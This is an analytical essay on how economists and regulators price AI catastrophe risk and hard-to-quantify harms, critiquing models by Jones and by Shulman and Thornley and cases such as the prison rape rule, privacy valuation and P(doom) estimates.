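δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀ and falls as spending rises, but spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The parameter α determines how quickly the risk falls.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
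| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate (this sets α) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10m, or about 180 years of consumption | $5m to $15m |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%, the lowest of the cases Jones lists. The highest is 29.5%, which he gets by also counting one future generation as large as the present population. Across 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, the average was 8.1%. In about 65% of runs, the best level was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

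### The baseline in dollars

These percentages look wrong when converted into dollars. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At the model's own value of $10 million a life, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 a person, so the model's optimal plan costs about four times what it is worth. Even removing all of the removable risk, half a percentage point, would be worth only $50,000.

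The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of income. The mismatch is easiest to see in the shortcut formula he offers for intuition, which subtracts 20% from 60% to get 40% of GDP. The 60% is a share of one year's GDP, paid once, while the 20% is a share of each year's GDP for ten years. Spread over ten years, the 60% becomes 6% a year, and subtracting 20% gives a negative number, which means the spending isn't worthwhile.

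With the units matched, the full equation gives zero in the baseline and in ten of the eleven variations Jones reports. It gives about 5% of GDP in the other variation, which counts a future generation. Jones used the same inputs and reported the same results in slides from August 2025.

This result depends heavily on how effective spending on AI safety is assumed to be, for which Jones offers a wide range and no data, so it doesn't show that such spending is a waste. In his baseline, spending a whole year of American output, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. When spending reduces the risk so little, it is not surprising that the best choice is to spend nothing.

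On the closing slide of his talk, Jones proposes spending a more modest $100 billion a year, which he calls "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that is $1 trillion, or about $2,900 for each American. At $10 million a life, the spending is worth its cost if it cuts the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. On the baseline curve, $1 trillion cuts it by only about 0.01 points. But on that curve the second trillion reduces risk almost as much as the first, whereas in most safety work the cheap and obvious precautions come early. The proposal passes if the first trillion is three times as effective as the curve implies, but nobody has measured whether it is.

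### A case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley skip the effectiveness curve and assume a cut in risk directly. They argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They object to the common argument for prevention, which is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. If those lives count fully, they say, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for a minuscule cut in the risk, and voters would never accept that.

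They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate a risk of about 1.85% per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war). They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.

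With a world population below 9 billion, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people means 181,500 fewer expected deaths. Valuing each death avoided at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7% reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the department's current value of $14.2 million, the same calculation gives about $1.3 trillion after discounting.

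That last calculation does not use Ord's probabilities, which only make it believable that the risk is large enough to cut by 0.1 points. The result depends on the size of the cut, which Shulman and Thornley admit they have no room to defend in full. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their own best guess is five times higher. This thought experiment explains their guess but gives no evidence for it. With a cut of 0.05 points, the benefit falls to $323 billion and the package fails the cost-benefit test on these inputs.

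Their strongest evidence concerns pandemics. The world has had roughly one as bad as Covid-19 per century, whereas there is no comparable record for AI. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth about $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

A package can also pass a cost-benefit test when some of its parts cost more than they are worth. The largest new item in this one is a network to monitor wastewater for dangerous organisms, which would cost about $122 billion over the decade. If it supplied only a tenth of the total cut in risk, it would be worth $65 billion and the government should drop it, even though the package would still pass. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, about 3% of the itemised costs. On the authors' cautious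 inputs, that spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but the average for the package doesn't show whether any particular AI programme would achieve it.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from forecasts made in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and people with strong forecasting records gave probabilities for various disasters. Multiplying the forecasters' probabilities of AI extinction by world population gives about 2.9 million expected deaths by 2050 and 39.3 million by 2100. The post then values these deaths country by country, because the VSL differs between countries.

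If Americans make up 4% of the deaths by 2050, about 116,000 Americans would die. At $14.1 million per death, preventing those deaths would be worth $1.6 trillion before discounting. That is the most that removing the entire risk could be worth, so a government still has to estimate what share of the risk a policy removes. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 about eight times higher than the forecasters did, and using their estimate would raise the valuation in proportion.

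### Large risks and limited incomes

All of these calculations take a price from risks of about 1 in 10,000 to one person at a time and apply it to a risk that everyone shares. Income limits what people can pay to remove large risks. At $10 million a life, removing a 10% risk is worth $1 million, which most people do not have and could not borrow. Giving up each dollar also hurts more as people have fewer left.

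The table shows how much this matters for a person who consumes $56,000 a year and values the rest of their life at $10 million. It uses Jones's formula for satisfaction, without discounting.

| Risk removed | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay out of one year's consumption | Most the person would pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | about $980 | about $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | about $36,000 | about $85,000 |
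| 10% | $1,000,000 | about $53,000 | about $360,000 |

For a 1% risk, simple multiplication is not far off if people can spread the payments. For a 10% risk, it gives a figure nearly three times too high. An earlier study of Covid-19 by Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) found the same pattern. Avoiding a mortality rate of 0.44% was worth 28% of a year's consumption, while avoiding a rate of 0.81% was worth 41%, less than the 52% that simple multiplication would give.

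The limit on what people can pay to avoid a risk does not cap what they would demand for accepting one, and there may be no sum large enough for them to accept certain death. This matters for AI because companies create the risk and most of the people who bear it never agreed to it. If the public has a right not to face the danger, the relevant figure is the compensation people would accept, which the table understates.

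Shulman and Thornley answer the objection about income well. Even if a catastrophe would kill everyone, a policy may reduce its probability only slightly. Their package lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 and costs about $1,200 a person over ten years. That reduction is larger than the risks in most wage studies, but people can afford the package, and the straight-line price is still roughly right. The objection is much more serious for proposals to spend a tenth of GDP.

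### Everyone at once

A 1 in 10,000 risk of death for each of 340 million Americans means 34,000 expected deaths, whether the deaths would be scattered across the country, as in car accidents, or there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies together. The value of a statistical life (VSL) puts the same price on both risks. Wage studies cannot test whether that is right, because they cover jobs such as roofing, where workers die one at a time and their families, colleagues and country survive them.

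Two economists who commented on Jones's work raised this point. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, asked whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepted Jones's conclusion that society should invest much more, but looked for evidence of what governments will pay to prevent extinction.

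Her example is asteroid defence. She roughly estimates that $3 billion of American spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 4,000 fewer expected deaths. The cost per death averted is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA.

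The $0.75 million figure is weak evidence that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier assumes that each extra dollar would have reduced the risk as much as the last. If a few missions can achieve most of the possible reduction, the figure shows only that the work was cheap. She offers other explanations for the low spending. The public may not grasp such small probabilities, and each country benefits from what others spend, so each has a reason to spend less itself. Almost all the money for asteroid defence has come from the United States and Europe.

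Free-riding is likely to be worse for AI than it was in the pandemic, when someone who stayed home protected mainly themselves and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, including its rivals, who may use the opportunity to develop AI faster. The VSL measures what safety is worth to Americans, but Congress also needs to know how much safety American money will buy if other governments respond by taking more risks.

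Extinction also poses a problem for an argument economists often use to defend cost-benefit analysis, that the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose and still be better off. If a government skips a safety rule and everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or be paid. The usual reply is that people make the comparison beforehand, each weighing a lower risk against its cost, just as they do when buying a safer car. I think that reply doesn't depend on anyone surviving the disaster.

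But the reply covers only what people would pay for their own survival. Most people also care whether their children and their country outlive them, and a price based on risks to individual workers leaves most of that out. This suggests that adding up individual lives gives too low a figure for extinction, although Chevalier mentions the opposite possibility, that people see extinction as less costly than the sum.

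The figure excludes future people because they have no wages to study and cannot answer surveys. Shulman and Thornley leave them out deliberately. They calculate that people alive in 2025 would account for about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035, so their package passes a cost-benefit test without counting anyone else. They also suggest that governments fund projects aimed mainly at the distant future, such as refuges, to the extent that living citizens want to pay for them.

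### Deaths caused by the cost of regulation

Opponents of regulation use similar arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that compliance costs make people poorer, and poorer people die younger. Economists call the amount of spending that leads to one extra death the value of an induced death. A rule that costs more than this per life saved would cause more deaths than it prevents.

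OMB used the argument in 1992 against a proposed rule on workplace air contaminants that would have cost $163 million a year. Officials divided this cost by $7.5 million, an estimate of the value of an induced death, and got about 22 extra deaths a year, compared with the 8 to 13 that the rule was expected to prevent.

Later estimates are higher. *The Cost-Per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999) put the figure at about $15 million, based on how lower incomes lead to unhealthy habits such as smoking. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) put it at about $109 million, based on how much of each extra dollar people spend on reducing their risk of death. At $109 million, the 1992 rule would have caused one or two deaths a year and saved far more lives.

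Low income damages health, but bad health also lowers income, so a simple comparison of rich and poor exaggerates the harm from losing income. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?*, Ruhm (2000) even found that an American state's death rate fell by about 0.5% when its unemployment rate rose by one percentage point. A temporary recession is not the same as a permanent loss of income, but the finding makes it harder to justify treating each lost dollar as a fixed fraction of a death. It also matters who pays, because a cost that falls on the shareholders of an AI company will do less harm to health than one that raises the price of food.

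Counting the deaths caused by a rule's cost adds little to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The cost already reflects the value of everything people would have bought with the money, including medical care and safer cars, so adding these deaths counts part of it twice. Requiring a rule to prevent more deaths than its cost causes is also usually an easier test to pass than cost-benefit analysis. If it takes $109 million in costs to cause one death, any rule that costs less than $14 million per life saved will pass. Shulman and Thornley's package would cause about 3,700 deaths if each $109 million in costs caused one death, or 27,000 if each $15 million did, compared with the 181,500 deaths it is supposed to prevent.

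For AI, a better version of the argument counts the lives lost when cures arrive late. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-off risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. According to his slides, people should accept a risk of up to 33% if their satisfaction rises fairly steadily with income, but only 2% or less if extra income soon stops adding much. If AI also halves death rates by curing diseases, even the second group should accept a risk of about 25%, because it makes no difference to them whether they die of cancer or of AI.

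Both that result and the case for safety spending depend on treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that sum has a reason to reject the 25%, but that view doesn't justify spending less on safety.

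## Can a harm be priced if there is no true quantity to measure?

Economists who price extinction can count deaths, but discrimination, loss of privacy and the other harms that British and Californian officials described but did not quantify are often harder to count. People also disagree about whether a price on some of these harms would mean anything.

The simplest reason a harm has no price is that nobody sells what is lost. If a developer drains a wetland, people downstream lose its protection against floods. That protection has no market price, but engineers can measure how much water the wetland holds back and work out what a wall that did the same job would cost.

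Sometimes people have no settled preference to discover. If asked what they would pay to save a rare newt in the wetland, the same residents will probably name a sum, even though most had never thought about the newt before.

Many people also think that some harms should not be traded against money. If an employer rejects a woman because of her race, she may know exactly how much pay she lost and still deny that this amount measures the wrong done to her.

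Other harms have no agreed unit. If AI systems make more of the decisions in courts, banks and ministries, people may lose control of those institutions. But nobody has settled what one unit of lost control would be, so an analyst has no quantity to multiply by a price.

| Why there is no price | Example | What a stated price would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sells it | Flood protection from a wetland | What people would give up to keep it, or the cost of a substitute |
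| People have no settled preference | Survival of a rare newt | How people respond to one particular question |
| Many people think money should not buy it | Equal treatment by an employer | What people would spend to prevent the wrong, or what a court would award for it |
| There is no agreed unit | Loss of human control over institutions | Nothing, until someone chooses a unit |

### What surveys measure

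When there is no market to study, economists usually ask people what they would pay. The best-known survey of this kind followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Carson and colleagues (1992), working for the state of Alaska, asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was $31 per household, or about $2.8 billion nationwide.

Exxon funded studies critical of the method. In the most famous one, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. People offered $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents per bird in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the last. The price an analyst gets for a bird therefore depends heavily on how many birds the question mentions.

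Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) explained such results by arguing that people's answers express an attitude. People feel bad about birds dying in oil, and they state how bad they feel in dollars because the survey asked for dollars. The feeling is real, but it hardly changes with the number of birds.

A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reviewed the method for the US government in 1993 and concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. In its defense, Carson (1997) listed some thirty studies in which people offered more money when more was being protected. That is a fairly weak test, though. A study passes if people offer 10% more for ten times as many birds, but an analyst still can't multiply a price per bird by a number of birds.

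The second problem is that two questions that sound equivalent can get different answers: what would you pay to get this, and what would you accept to go without it? For small, ordinary goods the answers should be close. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to some subjects at random. The owners wanted about $7 to part with a mug, while people without one would pay about $3.

The gap between what people demand to give up a good and what they would pay to get it is wider for goods that nobody normally buys. Horowitz and McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times as much as they would pay. The ratio was about three for ordinary private goods and about ten for public and other non-market goods.

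Part of this gap is reasonable, since income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. Hanemann (1991) showed that the two figures can also differ greatly when nothing else would replace the loss. Part of the gap seems to come from unfamiliarity. It disappeared when Plott and Zeiler (2005) gave people practice and anonymity in a mug experiment, but nobody can practise selling an ecosystem. *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the British campaign group The Corner House, similarly criticises analysts for putting on one scale things that no one has experience of comparing.

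### The prison rape rule

In 2003 Congress unanimously passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act, which told the US Department of Justice to set national standards for preventing sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. The department's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) put a dollar value on avoiding each of 17 categories of abuse. This is the hardest case for cost-benefit analysis because the harm is a violent crime against people in the government's custody.

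Officials estimated that more than 209,400 people were victims in 2008, and that full compliance with the standards would cost $468.5 million a year. They used two values for an adult victim in the most serious category, $310,000 and $480,000.

The $310,000 comes from a survey by Cohen and colleagues (2004). They asked people whether they would vote for a proposal that charged every household a certain amount to prevent one in ten crimes of a given type in their community. To get a price per crime, an analyst multiplies the typical payment by the number of households and divides by the number of crimes prevented. Suppose 100,000 households would each pay $120 to prevent 50 rapes, a tenth of those in their community. The price per rape is then $12 million divided by 50, or $240,000. The survey's actual figure was $237,000 in 2000 dollars, which officials adjusted for inflation.

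The survey did not tell people how common rape was, so in the example they never saw the 50. If the true number were 100, the same answers would give a price of $120,000. The price therefore depends on a number the respondents did not know, and the bird study suggests that knowing it might not have changed their answers much.

For the other value, officials began with a study by Miller and colleagues (2007) of the cost of sexual violence in Minnesota. In 2011 dollars, its estimate was $201,865 per adult rape victim, about 85% of it for suffering and lost quality of life. Miller's team had used jury awards and settlements to estimate the cost of suffering. They worked out how awards rose with a victim's medical bills and lost wages and varied with factors such as age, then applied that relationship to typical victims.

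Officials then adapted the figures to prison. They removed lost wages, doubled the cost of mental health care, and cut the cost of pregnancy by 90% because most victims were men. They had no study of costs in prison, so they set several of these multipliers by judgement. The result was about $160,000 for a victim without injury or repeated abuse, and $480,000 for the most serious category. Almost all of the difference arises because officials multiplied by three for repeated abuse.

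The $480,000 jury-based figure is higher than the $310,000 survey figure only because officials applied the multiplier to the first and not the second. The multiplier would have raised the survey figure to about $930,000, and without it the jury-based figure is only about half the survey figure. The department called the survey figure a willingness to pay and the jury-based figure a willingness to accept, which makes the difference look like the usual gap between those two measures. But nobody had asked people what they would accept. A jury decides what an offender or an institution owes after the harm has happened, not the sum for which a person would agree to suffer it.

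Officials also made moral choices in the calculation. They considered whether the public might pay less to protect prisoners than people outside, but refused to lower the value on those grounds because Congress had passed the law partly to counter that attitude. One organisation asked them to double the survey figure because the government has a special duty to people it locks up. Officials accepted that the constitutional right might make the harm worse, but they had no data to support a particular increase, so they made none. They were right to exclude prejudice, but the price then depends partly on their judgment about which public preferences should count, so it isn't simply a measurement of what the public wants.

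The department calculated that the standards would pay for themselves if they spared about 1,671 people a year from abuse, or 0.8% of the victims. It did not estimate how much abuse they would prevent. Other ways of counting victims and pricing the harm gave numbers from 1,667 to 2,329. If every price put on the harm were ten times too high, the standards would have to spare about 16,700 people a year, or 8% of victims. So the exact price mattered less than whether the standards would work.

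The department left dignity and equality out of the total and described them in words. It wrote that when considering the unpriced benefits, "these values stand paramount".

### Heinzerling's criticism

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that scores regulatory analyses, gave the department's study of the proposed rule four out of five for how verifiable its data were. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, thought the whole exercise was a moral mistake. In a post that the Center for Progressive Reform republished in June 2012, she wrote that the department had asked what victims would pay to avoid rape and what they would accept in exchange for being raped. She argued that rape is a crime because the victim does not consent, and that a method that treats harm as an exchange assumes consent.

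This is a fair description of the theory but a less fair one of the numbers. One set came from voters' answers about taxes and the other from juries' decisions about damages, and neither required anyone to imagine selling their consent. The department invited the criticism by labelling jury awards as willingness to accept.

Heinzerling's objection to the purpose of the analysis is harder to answer. Congress had already limited the cost by forbidding standards that imposed "substantial additional costs" on prisons. The department showed in a few sentences that full compliance would add only 0.6% to the $79.5 billion the country spent on prisons and jails. According to Heinzerling, the rule would have been the same without the 168-page study, which the White House could have waived.

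She was also appalled that the department had first valued rape without physical force at a fifth of rape with force, and had needed public comments to correct it. But the episode can also be read as a reason to write such numbers down. People saw that the ratio was wrong because officials had written it down, and officials then changed it. If the first draft had said only that the department took all forms of abuse seriously, an official could have kept believing in the one-fifth ratio without anyone outside knowing.

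Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, defends explicit valuation on similar grounds. He argues that people outside a decision may legitimately want to know why officials chose one thing over another, and that spelling out the values makes it harder to push through a decision the public would reject if it understood the reasons. But he also argues that people can often agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it, and that forcing them to state exact grounds may destroy the agreement. For example, Congress could agree unanimously to reduce prison rape without agreeing on a table of 17 prices.

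### Things people value in different ways

Heinzerling makes the general form of her objection with Ackerman in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) and in their later book, *Priceless*. They argue that life, health and nature have no meaningful price, so an analyst who assigns one replaces a moral question with a technical one. They also reject the claim that the method is transparent, since few citizens can follow the calculations.

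The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. For example, people use a tool, respect a stranger and love a friend. Part of valuing a friend is refusing to sell the friendship, so being willing to sell it only for a high price does not show that someone values it highly. Anderson also distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they argue for as citizens. If a citizen says that a welfare office should not cut off benefits without explanation, others can accept or rebut her claim. A survey that records her view as $12 a year leaves out her reason for holding it.

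*Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler and Posner, 1999) defends cost-benefit analysis without relying on the traditional argument that it maximises a total of everyone's preferences, with none weighted or excluded. It argues that the method is a practical procedure for agencies that usually tracks people's well-being better than the alternatives, but does not define what is right. On this view, an agency can disregard preferences that rest on ignorance or malice, which is roughly what the Justice Department did when it set aside the public's low regard for prisoners.

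Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA when the prison rule went through review, argues in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000) that people overreact to vivid dangers and neglect dull ones, and that adding up the effects corrects for this. He treats the totals as information for the decision and accepts that officials may give weight to values they cannot quantify, such as dignity. Amy Sinden, Heinzerling's ally in this debate, replied in *Cost-Benefit Lite* (2004) that the analysis Sunstein recommends is less modest than it sounds.

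Sunstein's argument works well where there is something to count. A frightening news story about a biased hiring tool may lead officials to neglect a less newsworthy tool that wrongly rejects a hundred times as many people. Counting the wrongful rejections would correct this error, and officials would not need to price them.

Sen accepts weighing costs and benefits. He points out that opponents of India's Narmada dam also talked about costs, including the homes it would flood, when they attacked the official analysis. He sees no difficulty in counting the violation of a right among a policy's bad consequences. But he objects to using market prices to value everything, as if it were all for sale. The amount one person will pay to save a river, unlike the amount they will pay for toothpaste, often depends on what others pay, because one household's contribution achieves nothing on its own.

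Sen also shows how to make some decisions without a single price. If people disagree about how much weight to give privacy, but one option comes out ahead at every weight that any of them defends, they can choose that option without settling the argument. If the best option changes within that range of weights, somebody must settle the disagreement.

### Price more, or price less?

Richard Revesz, who ran OIRA from 2023 to 2025, argues in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014) that agencies should put numbers on more of the benefits they now describe in words. Many benefits that once seemed impossible to quantify were later quantified routinely, and readers tend to ignore whatever stays out of the total. In 1985, for example, the EPA priced part of the harm that leaded petrol did to children by counting the cost of medical treatment and remedial teaching. The estimate left out much of the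 harm, but the benefits still easily exceeded the cost of a stricter limit, and the agency adopted one.

Sinden's *Formality and Informality in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015) recommends less precision where the data are poor, and describes methods ranging from informal to formal. In the most informal, a person lists the pros and cons and judges which are weightier. In the most formal, an analyst prices everything and looks for the exact point at which a stricter rule would cost more than it gained. The formal method works only if the analyst has priced nearly all of the important effects. If an agency prices half of them and subtracts costs from benefits, the resulting figure looks formal but means very little.

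Revesz and Sinden disagree less if one asks why the price is missing. Lead poisoning had a quantity to measure, and researchers could find out what treatment cost, so the work Revesz recommends made sense. More research will not find a price for equal treatment, because people who refuse to trade it for money do not refuse for lack of information. For that kind of harm, Sinden's informal comparison is more honest. Revesz is still right that readers tend to ignore words beside a large number, such as the net loss on the first page of the British assessment. The remedy may be to leave out the misleading total, since adding a dubious price for discrimination would only produce another one.

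### Does every decision imply a price?

Defenders of pricing argue that governments have limited money, so they must decide how much to spend on preventing each harm, and whatever they decide implies a price. If a rule costs C and prevents n cases of a harm, then adopting it implies that each case is worth at least C/n to prevent, and rejecting it implies that each is worth at most C/n. On this view, officials who refuse to state a price still use one without examining it.

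The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on n, the number of people the Justice Department's standards would protect each year, and the department never estimated it. The cost per person is about $47,000 if the standards protect 10,000 people a year and about $2.3 million if they protect 200. At the department's break-even number of 1,671 it is $280,000, but officials calculated 1,671 from the prices they had already chosen, so dividing by it mostly returns those prices.

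Even when n is known, different decisions can imply contradictory prices. Suppose a prison service spends $1 million on cameras that prevent two assaults, but rejects staff training that would prevent ten for the same cost. Paying for the cameras implies that preventing an assault is worth at least $500,000, while rejecting the training implies that it is worth at most $100,000.

Real decisions vary even more than this. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) found costs ranging from net savings to more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. Some of these measures were never put into practice, so the range overstates how inconsistent governments have been. Even so, it is hard to infer a public valuation of life from figures that vary this much.

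Defenders answer that the contradictions are useful because they expose waste. They do, and this is the most useful thing an implied price can do. In the prison example, moving the money from cameras to training would prevent eight more assaults, but anyone can see this by counting assaults, without knowing what an assault is worth in dollars.

We can infer a price from a decision only if the officials were also free to decide otherwise. Congress required the Justice Department to issue standards. If the department would have issued the same ones whether it valued preventing a rape at $100,000 or at $10 million, we can't tell from the decision which value it held. An implied price is informative mainly when the same officials choose repeatedly between similar measures with known effects, as a highways department does with crash barriers. Governments have made very few comparable decisions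 about AI.

Limiting what is spent on preventing a harm is also different from permitting the harm at a price. A city might spend $5 million a year on preventing assaults, rather than $50 million, because it has other uses for the money. It will still prosecute anyone who commits an assault and offers to pay. A limited prevention budget therefore does not answer Anderson's argument, but that argument does not show that the budget should be unlimited either. Heinzerling did not say it should, since she was content with the limit on cost that Congress had set.

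The distinction matters for AI because many AI rules decide what companies may do. If officials reject a ban on a discriminatory hiring tool because the ban would cost employers $50 million, they are letting the discrimination continue to save employers that money. This is much closer to selling permission than setting a police budget is, so Anderson's objection applies more strongly.

### Privacy

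The California Privacy Protection Agency priced only the reduction in cybercrime when it assessed the benefits of the California rules. In its statement of reasons, it wrote that the main benefits were "not immediately calculable into dollars and cents" because privacy benefits are abstract (citing Sinden), data are limited, businesses differ in how they protect privacy and respond to rules, and the benefits may take years to appear.

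Of the reasons given, only the abstractness of privacy suggests that a price might be meaningless. The others are ordinary difficulties that better data or more time could reduce, and an analyst could start pricing several of the harms on the agency's list now. Victims of identity theft lose money and spend hours cancelling cards and correcting records. Those hours can be counted, and economists routinely use wages to value them. Some victims of stalking or harassment pay for medical treatment. The agency could have priced these harms and still described the fear and loss of control in words.

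People don't seem to have a settled price for privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave some shoppers a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous and let them swap it for a $12 card that did not. About half kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, but only about a tenth did. Both groups chose between the same two cards, so most of the difference came from which card they started with.

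Sunstein and Angela Winegar found a larger gap in a survey published as *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019). The median American would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private, but would demand $80 a month to give companies access to it.

This could reverse the result for a privacy rule. California has roughly 30 million adults. If they typically value full privacy at $5 a month, it is worth $1.8 billion a year to them, and at $80 it is worth $28.8 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the state's rules deliver a tenth of full privacy. The benefit is then $180 million or $2.9 billion a year. The agency's economists expected ongoing costs of roughly $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion, so the benefit falls short of the costs at $5 a month and easily exceeds them at $80.

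The choice between the survey's two figures depends on who owns the data. If people already have a right to control their data, a company that wants it should have to buy it, and the $80 is relevant. The $5 is relevant if companies may use the data unless someone pays them to stop. An analyst who picks either figure has therefore taken a side on ownership, which a better survey would not settle. California's voters largely answered that question in 2020, when they approved a law giving consumers more control over their data.

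The agency also thought that cognitive biases make consumers poor judges of privacy risks. If so, neither figure is a reliable guide to how much harm people would suffer.

The agency said it could not calculate the main benefits of privacy, but it asked businesses to weigh them. Its draft rules would have prohibited a company from processing personal data when the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. A company can compare a serious intrusion with a trivial convenience without pricing either. This kind of comparison is Sinden's informal analysis, and the agency could have used it openly for its own rules.

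### Discrimination and control

Discrimination has more measurable effects. An analyst with access to a company's records could estimate how many applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects, how long they stay unemployed, and how much less they earn. These estimates would improve on the British officials' "Medium", but they would miss most of what people object to in discrimination.

Suppose the tool rejects a Black applicant for a $60,000 job and the company hires an equally good white applicant instead. Cost-benefit analysis treats the salary as a transfer, because one applicant gains what the other loses, and transfers cancel out. The Department of Justice used the same reasoning when it refused to count lower payments to victims of prison abuse as a benefit of its standards. So if a biased tool always picks equally good workers, the net loss in salaries is zero, however many people it rejects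 because of their race. An analyst can add a value for unfairness, but that value has to come from a judgement about how much unfairness matters.

Human control over institutions is harder still to measure, because different units can rank the same institutions differently. Suppose two banks use AI to decide on loans. At one, an employee signs every decision but has never overruled the system. At the other, the system decides 90% of cases alone, while staff review the rest and regularly change the rules it follows. The first bank is under more human control if the unit is the share of decisions a person signs, but the second is if the unit is how often people change the outcome. People have to agree on what they mean by control before anyone can measure which bank has lost more of it.

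A price per decision is also unlikely to hold as the number of decisions grows. Sen warns that adding up costs and benefits with fixed weights is safest for small changes. Handing one more loan decision to a machine may do society almost no harm while people still make the other million, but a great deal once nobody knows how to make them. An analyst who multiplied today's price by a million would miss that increase in harm.

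Officials can still regulate the parts of the problem that can be measured. They might require every bank to be able to resume payments within 48 hours of losing its AI system. Engineers can test that, accountants can work out what it costs, and customers can say what a shorter outage would be worth to them. The resulting price would be an estimate of the value of restoring payments. But a bank could meet the requirement while its staff kept approving whatever the system recommended.

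## Where do probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from, and do they measure anything?

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability as well as a price. For the heaters, officials could take the probability from fire-service records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so Jones's 1% and Ord's 10% are judgements. People call such a figure a P(doom), meaning someone's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. By September 2026 the term had reached general news, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) noted that questions about it were increasing.

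*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from several researchers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and nobody coordinates a slowdown. Because the estimates differ in their timeframes and conditions, it makes little sense to rank or average them.

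### What a probability can mean when the event happens at most once

A probability can be a frequency. "One heater in 20,000 starts a small fire each year" describes heaters, and anyone with the records can check it. Human extinction has no frequency, because it has never happened and could happen only once. Shulman and Thornley use the language of frequency to describe a huge set of imagined worlds, but nobody can count those worlds.

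A probability can also be a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is that something will happen. Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief about the same event, but each person's probabilities must be consistent. For example, their probabilities for extinction and survival must add up to 100%, and extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. Consistency is a weak requirement, since a person who says 0.001% and a person who says 90% can both meet it.

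Another approach is to ask what someone would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. If you would buy it for anything below $30 and sell it for anything above, your betting rate for rain is 30%. Bets discourage people from stating numbers they don't mean. But a ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone who is sure it will, since nobody would be around to collect.

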